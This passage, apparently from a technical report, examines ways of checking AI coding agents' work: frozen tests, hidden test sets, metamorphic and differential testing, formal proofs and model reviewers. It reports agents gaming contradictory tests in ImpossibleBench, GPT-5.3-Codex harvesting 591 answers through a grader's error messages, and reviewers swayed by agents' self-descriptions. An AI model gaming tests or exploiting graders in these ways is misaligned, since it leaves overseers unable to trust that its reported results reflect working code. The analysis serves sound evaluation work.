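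Once the researchers ran those tests properly, detection hardly changed, but the two-phase verifier still blocked 8 correct programs. Only 0.7% of its tests failed the reference program because of a real misjudgment, but if each test in a suite of 100 has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, the suite has about a 50% chance of containing at least one that blocks correct code. Even after the researchers removed every test that the reference program failed, the verifier still blocked two correct programs. Both blocks came from tests that required the service to accept passwords made of characters it can't encode, a case the specification doesn't address.

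None of these false alarms led the builder to break a correct program, but a weaker builder might have changed its code in response.

### A tester and a repairer

*ExecCritic* studies a weaker builder, in a setup where one agent writes a test and another repairs the code. The test agent has five attempts to write a test that fails on the faulty code. The harness then freezes the test so that the repair agent can't change it, and submits the first patch that passes.

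A test that fails on the faulty code may still be wrong, because a test that demands something absurd would fail too. The researchers therefore also ran each test on the developers' fix, without telling either agent the result. An untrained Qwen model with 35 billion parameters produced a test that failed before the fix and passed after it in only 22.2% of its attempts, compared with 87.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

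The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that the repair agent solved with tests from different sources. Both versions of the agent use the same Qwen model.

| Source of the frozen tests | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark's official tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

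Tests from the untrained Qwen model made both repair agents perform worse, even though a separate agent had written them. Having a separate agent write the tests stops the builder from weakening them to suit its code, but the tests can still be bad, and an agent that must pass a bad test can spoil a good patch.

Imitating 5,000 examples from DeepSeek, a stronger model, raised the Qwen test agent's success rate from 22.2% to 39.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.2%. The reward was highest for a test that rejected the faulty code, accepted the developers' fix and correctly sorted up to eight other patches into right and wrong. When the agent instead started from GPT-5.6 Sol examples that left out the model's reasoning, it reached 35.4% after imitation and only 36.2% after reinforcement learning. The DeepSeek examples included the reasoning, so the gap could be due to either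 the source model or the missing reasoning.

Training on Python bugs carried over to Rust (66.7%) and C++ (58.3%), but much less to C (26.1%) and hardly at all to Java (2.4%).

Together, the two trained agents solved 72.6% of tasks, 11.4 points more than the untrained repair agent without a separate tester. Training the repair agent produced most of that gain, 7.1 points, even without tests, and the tests added the other 4.3 points.

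Two ablations, each changing one part of the training, help explain the repair agent's contribution. A repair agent with ordinary training, which never practised revising a patch in response to a fixed test, scored 70.3% with the same tests. The full training also gave an extra reward for solving the task at the first attempt. Without that reward, the first patch was right less often (66.4% instead of 68.3%) and the final score was 71.4%, perhaps because the agent had learned to rely on the feedback. In another comparison, a repair agent trained with feedback from generated tests scored 1.7 points lower than one trained with an official test.

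None of these comparisons isolates the value of a separate tester, because the full system used more computing power than the baseline and no version had the repair agent write and freeze an equally good test in its own session. The benefit also depended on the tasks. With GPT-5.6 in both roles, frozen tests raised the score from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 61.6% to 62.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. SWE-Bench Pro tasks have more official tests on average, so one test aimed at a single behaviour probably left much of the task unchecked.

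### How feedback uses up hidden tests

When GPT-5.6 instead received the results of SWE-Bench Pro's official tests while it worked, it scored 73.4%. Some of that rise must reflect real repairs. But the same tests then graded the patches, so the score can't show how many repairs would work in other cases.

A hidden test is informative because nobody has shaped the code to pass it. Each result the builder receives makes that less true, even if the builder never sees the test or tries to game it. Suppose an agent saves 20 versions of a program, each of which would pass 70% of all possible tests. It submits them all to the same 100 hidden tests and keeps the version with the highest score. If the versions' failures are independent of one another, that version will score about 79% by luck alone, but it will average only 70% on 100 new tests.

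Detailed feedback uses up hidden tests faster than a bare score does, because each counterexample reveals a hidden case to the builder. Once the shop's builder knows that an order of exactly 50 euros fails, a later pass on that order shows only that it fixed what it was told about. In Sion and April's procedure, the verifier runs the same frozen tests on each revised program, for at most three rounds, so a pass after a repair is weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt. Their study couldn't measure how much weaker, because no program needed a repair.

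Repeated feedback also gives an agent more chances to game the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate across models on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%. It also raised the average rate of gaming on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. Letting agents stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's gaming from 54% to 9%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

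Hidden tests can also leak by accident. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), models made a series of changes to the same project. In an early run, the researchers graded each change inside the agent's workspace and left the hidden tests there. While working on the next change, the agent could see the tests for all the earlier ones. These tests helped it avoid breaking old features and revealed names and conventions that later tests relied on. The researchers then switched to saving the agent's files and grading a disposable copy.

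Error messages can also reveal answers. During the development of *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex found that the grading service's error reports exposed its data, and it collected all 591 practice questions with their answers. This gave it no advantage on a second set of questions, which it had never been able to query. A team that wants feedback during the work and a trustworthy result at the end therefore needs two sets of hidden tests. The verifier can take counterexamples from the first set during the work. The team runs the second set once, on the finished program, and then replaces it.

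## What can proofs, comparisons between runs and model reviewers add?

A separate verifier that writes ordinary tests still has to supply an expected output for every input, and it can get those outputs wrong. It can avoid supplying them by comparing several runs of a program, proving a statement about the code, or having a model read and judge the code.

### Relations between runs

Metamorphic testing checks whether the results of two or more runs fit together. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, trace the idea to a 1998 report by T. Y. Chen and others, and explain it with a program that computes sines. Suppose the program returns −0.5365 for sin(12). Few people could say whether that is right, but every sine obeys the rule

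sin(x) = sin(π − x)

The tester therefore runs the program on 12 and on π − 12, which is about −8.858. A correct program returns the same value both times, apart from rounding. A program that treated its input as degrees would return 0.208 and then −0.154, so the tester can detect the fault without knowing the sine of 12. A tool can repeat this check on thousands of random inputs.

The rule misses any error that affects both runs in the same way. A program that doubles every sine returns −1.073 both times. A second rule catches that error. For any a and b that add up to x,

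sin(x) = sin(a) × sin(π/2 − b) + sin(π/2 − a) × sin(b)

If the program doubles every sine, the left side doubles, but the right side quadruples because it multiplies sines together. A program that always returns 0 satisfies both rules. Checking one known value, such as sin(π/2) = 1, exposes it, so a few ordinary tests remain useful.

Similar relations exist for software that isn't based on a formula. Adding a word to a search query shouldn't increase the number of results. In the shop, the fee depends only on what the customer pays for the goods, so a 60-euro order with a 15-euro voucher should cost the same as a 45-euro order without one. The faulty voucher function returns 45 for the first order and 50 for the second, which reveals the bug.

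But someone has to choose the relation, and an agent that misread the voucher rule would choose the wrong one. It would expect a 15-euro voucher to lower the total by exactly 15 euros, a check that the faulty function passes and the correct function fails.

Agents can find useful relations in existing code. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that infers general properties a piece of code should have and then tests them. It found bugs in the widely used Python libraries NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, and developers have fixed several. Running the agent is cheap, but the researchers first had to check the reported bugs extensively by hand.

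### Comparing two programs

Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and looks for different outputs. The second program might be an older version, a competitor's product or an independent rewrite. The method works best when the two should agree exactly, for example when an agent rewrites the shop's code to run faster without changing any fees.

A difference between two programs' results doesn't show which program is wrong, or whether either is. When Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix, they judged fewer than a third certainly wrong. Two programs can also agree when both are wrong. If both versions of `shipping_fee` use `>` where the rule needs `>=`, they agree on every order, including one exactly at the threshold, which both get wrong. In the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, many pairs of programs written by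 agents failed on exactly the same inputs. Comparing such a pair reveals a fault only if the two wrong answers differ.

An agent repairing a bug can always compare its patched code with the code before the edit. Mohsin and colleagues used this comparison to judge the agent's own tests. Their system runs each new test with and without the patch, and it gives no credit to a test that passes both times, because such a test doesn't detect the bug. The system solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 46.8% for a baseline that made eight attempts at each task, and it needed about half as many steps. These gains can't be attributed to this check alone, because the system also tried different places to edit and ran the project's existing tests.

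Like ordinary tests, this check can't detect a misreading that the patch and the test share, because the test will fail on the old code and pass on the new code, as a good test would.

### How a proof covers every input

A formal proof requires a specification in mathematical form. For the shop, the specification could be that the fee is 0 for totals of at least 50 and 5 for totals below 50. The proof is a chain of logical steps from the code to that statement, and a program called a proof checker confirms each step.

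The proof for the corrected function, which tests `total >= 50`, has two cases. If the total is at least 50, the condition is true and the function returns 0. If the total is below 50, the condition is false and the function returns 5. These cases cover every possible total. The first case fails for the original function, which tests `total > 50`, because a total of exactly 50 makes the condition false. The function then returns 5 instead of 0, and the checker rejects the proof.

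Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, argue that coding benchmarks should require such proofs. Part of their case is statistical. If a fault affects a share ε of all inputs, the chance that k random tests all miss it is

(1 − ε)ᵏ

If the shop's orders range from 0.01 to 100 euros, only one of the 10,000 possible totals gets the wrong fee, so ε is 0.0001, and 1,000 random tests miss the fault about 90% of the time. The formula underestimates good testers' chance of finding this fault, because they would deliberately try an order of exactly 50. It better describes faults in places where nobody thought to look.

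In Barr and colleagues' terms, a proof checker is a sound oracle with respect to the formal specification, because whatever it accepts meets that specification. It isn't complete, since an agent may fail to find a proof for a correct program. A missing proof is therefore much weaker evidence of a fault than a failing test.

### Proofs of the wrong specification

The proof does not show whether the specification matches what the user wanted. The table gives the results for both versions of the shipping function under four specifications.

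| Formal specification | Original, faulty function | Corrected function |
|---|---|---|
| The fee is 0 or 5 | Proof succeeds | Proof succeeds |
| Above 50 the fee is 0, below 50 it is 5 | Proof succeeds | Proof succeeds |
| Above 50 the fee is 0, otherwise it is 5 | Proof succeeds | Proof fails |
| From 50 up the fee is 0, otherwise it is 5 | Proof fails | Proof succeeds |

The first two specifications are true but incomplete, since neither determines the fee for an input of exactly 50. The third contains the agent's misreading, so it accepts the faulty code and rejects the correct code.

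In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes a program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and a tool translates the program into Python. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the programs for the HumanEval problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of them, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be. For these, the verifier had confirmed properties such as that the program was well formed and would finish, but not that its answers were right. The earlier system's design didn't require more than this, so the mistake is to assume that a verified program is correct.

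The researchers' own system requires every proof to refer to a separate specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs on one set of tasks and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. Wrong tests may explain some of these failures, but weak specifications could also cause them. In one of the researchers' examples, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 meets that specification, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

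A team can test a specification by checking whether it rejects outputs known to be wrong. In the shop example, the team could check whether each specification in the table allows a fee of 5 on a 50-euro order. Only the last one forbids it. The oracle problem remains on a small scale, because somebody must already know that the fee of 5 is wrong.

A proof also depends on assumptions about everything the code runs on. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of the compression library zlib that had a proof in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. The fuzzing exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need in order to run. The proof covered the library but assumed that the runtime worked correctly.

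### The trial on benchmark tasks

Amrollahi and colleagues first tried proofs on two benchmarks of small Lean programs, Verina and VeriBench, whose tasks come with formal specifications. A model wrote each program. If the program passed its tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct. If those failed, it had up to 50 more to prove the program wrong with a counterexample.

| Model and benchmark | Passed the tests | Proved correct | Proved wrong | No verdict |
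|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Verina | 142 | 29 | 0 | 113 |
| GPT-5.1, Verina | 136 | 35 | 0 | 101 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, VeriBench | 60 | 1 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.1, VeriBench | 44 | 1 | 0 | 43 |

The models reached no verdict on 83% of the programs that passed their tests. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of these programs are probably correct, so the experiment measures how well the models could write proofs, not how often tests pass wrong code. Requiring a proof before release would have blocked most of the correct programs.

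The second trial used six bugs from SWE-bench that the projects' own test suites had missed. For each, the researchers wrote a specification in Lean that the developers' fix satisfied and the faulty code violated. One bug was in a SymPy function that lists derangements, which are rearrangements that leave no item in its original place. The function compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. Given the list 1, 0, it accepted 1, 0 as a derangement, although nothing had moved. The specification requires every accepted candidate to differ from the original list at every position.

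The specifications were short, with a median of 28 lines, but the trial makes the method look better than it is. The researchers chose the six from about twenty attempts and left out some that relied on assumptions that didn't hold in the rest of the project. They proved statements about small Lean models of the code, which could differ from the real Python. They also wrote each specification from a report of the bug. A developer with the same report could have written an ordinary test that caught it, and SWE-bench contains such tests for grading. The specification's advantage over such a test is that it covers every list, not only the reported one.

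The derangement specification is also deliberately incomplete, and a function that rejects every candidate would satisfy it. GenProg's typical repair, deleting the feature, would pass this proof. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that models could learn to game proofs, and expect the weak point to be the specification, since the checker follows fixed rules. They want human experts to review each specification while the benchmark is being built. They argue that this is easier than reviewing tests, because a specification states its requirement outright, while a reader has to infer the purpose of a test suite from examples. This argument is convincing for a 28-line specification, provided the reviewer can read Lean.

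### Proofs for 123 libraries

Those models were poor at writing proofs, but newer ones have managed far larger projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, using the kind of proofs that used to take experts years.

According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, the project began with software automatically converting the libraries' existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program crash. The proofs concern the compiled machine instructions, so they don't rely on the compiler translating the source code correctly. Claude also found and fixed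 hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

"Never crashes" is an implicit oracle, and the proofs extend it from the inputs someone tried to every input within the limit. That matters a great deal for security, because attackers look for inputs that nobody tried. But a proof of this kind doesn't show that a library does its job, and even the faulty shipping function could pass one. A unit test, by contrast, checks the exact answer, but only for one input.

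OpenNET puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. A checker verifies them, so nobody has to read them, but people do have to get the specifications right. In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. People still have to check about 26,000 other lines, which state the properties and describe how the processor behaves, because a mistake there could make the whole proof irrelevant. For these properties, unlike "never crashes", people had to guide the agent that wrote the specifications.

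### Telling an agent to use a method

In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu tested whether adding a line to the prompt would bring these benefits. The test used 26 prompts for the same job, writing a program for the compression format Zstd from its published specification. One prompt gave no advice on testing, and others named a method such as metamorphic testing, differential testing or Lean 4.

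Luu's *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra* reports that naming a method in the prompt mostly made GPT-5.6 Sol's results worse. The agent tended to apply a crude version of the method. When told to use fuzzing, for example, it generated random inputs that mostly exercised the same parts of the code. GPT-6 Astra applied the methods more sensibly, but it passed all the hidden tests in more than 99% of runs whatever the prompt, which left almost no room for a method to improve the results. On a harder task, the email protocol IMAP, some methods made fully correct programs somewhat more common but cost more, and the prompt without advice still did well.

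These results suggest that a developer should judge an agent's proof or metamorphic test by what it checks, not by the name of the method. They aren't evidence against the methods themselves, since an expert would choose the relation or specification with care.

### Reviewers that read the code

A model reviewer judges a patch without running it, so it needs no test environment. It can also assess things that no test measures, such as whether a change belongs in another file. The simplest reviewers give the whole patch one score.

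Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a reviewer of this kind in *SWE-RM*. It reads the full record of an agent's session and predicts "yes" or "no" to whether the agent solved the task. Its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of both answers. When an agent made 32 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, submitting the highest-scoring one raised the share solved from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash, and from 67.0% to 74.6% for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

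The reviewer's scores were only a rough guide to whether an individual attempt had succeeded. In one version, the reviewer scored a randomly chosen successful attempt above a randomly chosen failed one about 80% of the time for Flash and 75% for Max. Those pairs mix different tasks, so part of that accuracy could come from recognising easy tasks. The lower figure for Max suggests that a stronger agent's mistakes are harder to spot.

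Shum and colleagues trained the reviewer on attempts they had labelled by running tests. If a weak test passed a wrong patch, the reviewer learned to approve similar patches. They then scored its choices with the same kind of test. SWE-RM is therefore good evidence that a model can predict test results by reading, but weaker evidence that it can find the mistakes tests miss.

Having more attempts to choose from also makes it more likely that one is a wrong patch the reviewer scores too highly. Some versions trained on fewer than 5,000 examples therefore chose worse as the number of attempts grew. Reinforcement learning is even more sensitive to reviewer errors. Two early reviewers improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, but training went smoothly with one and collapsed with the other. The reviewer in the failed run was worse at separating good attempts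 from bad ones, and its scores matched the real success rate poorly. Adding a better reviewer's scores to training raised the share of tasks solved by 3 points over training on test results alone.

Another kind of reviewer uses a rubric, a checklist that a person or model writes from the task before grading. For a change to the shop's shipping code, the rubric might include the questions of whether an order of exactly 50 euros ships free and whether the patch stores customer data anywhere. With the second question, the reviewer would catch the line in the earlier example that saves addresses in a public file. The user can read the rubric and correct it. But if a model writes the rubric and misreads the voucher rule, the rubric will contain the same mistake as tests written by an agent that misread the rule.

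### Combining reviewers with tests

Tests and model reviewers miss different errors, so a hybrid method uses both. It can discard the patches that fail the tests and then have the reviewer rank the rest, since test results don't distinguish between patches that pass.

How much a reviewer adds depends on how often it approves wrong patches that have already passed the tests. The earlier suite, with p = 0.30 and q = 0.05, raises the chance that code is correct from 50% to 76%. Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones. If its errors are independent of the tests' errors, its approval raises the chance to 89%. If it instead approves 60% of the wrong patches that passed the tests, because it misses many of the same bugs, its approval raises the chance to only 81%.

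A reviewer does best when the fault is visible in the code. The cheats in Vaid's experiment had to contain something odd to satisfy an impossible test, and an AI reviewer rejected nearly all of them. Models had more trouble with the security weaknesses in Trad and colleagues' plausible patches. A more elaborate procedure may not help. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using models to find violations of a program's unwritten rules, and the simplest worked best.

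Unlike test runners and proof checkers, model reviewers can also be swayed by how an agent describes its work. A reviewer that reads the whole session, as SWE-RM does, sees the agent's claims about its own code. If the reviewer's score is used as a training reward, wording that raises the score is rewarded even when the code is no better. Showing the reviewer only the task and the patch hides those claims, but comments in the code can still persuade it, and it no longer sees what the agent tried.

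A reviewer built on the same model as the builder may also approve code because it resembles what the reviewer would have written. A team can measure this by having several models review the same patches, with the authors' names removed, when the team already knows the faults. If each model approves more wrong patches from its own family than the other reviewers do, the team should give less weight to its approval of that family's work.
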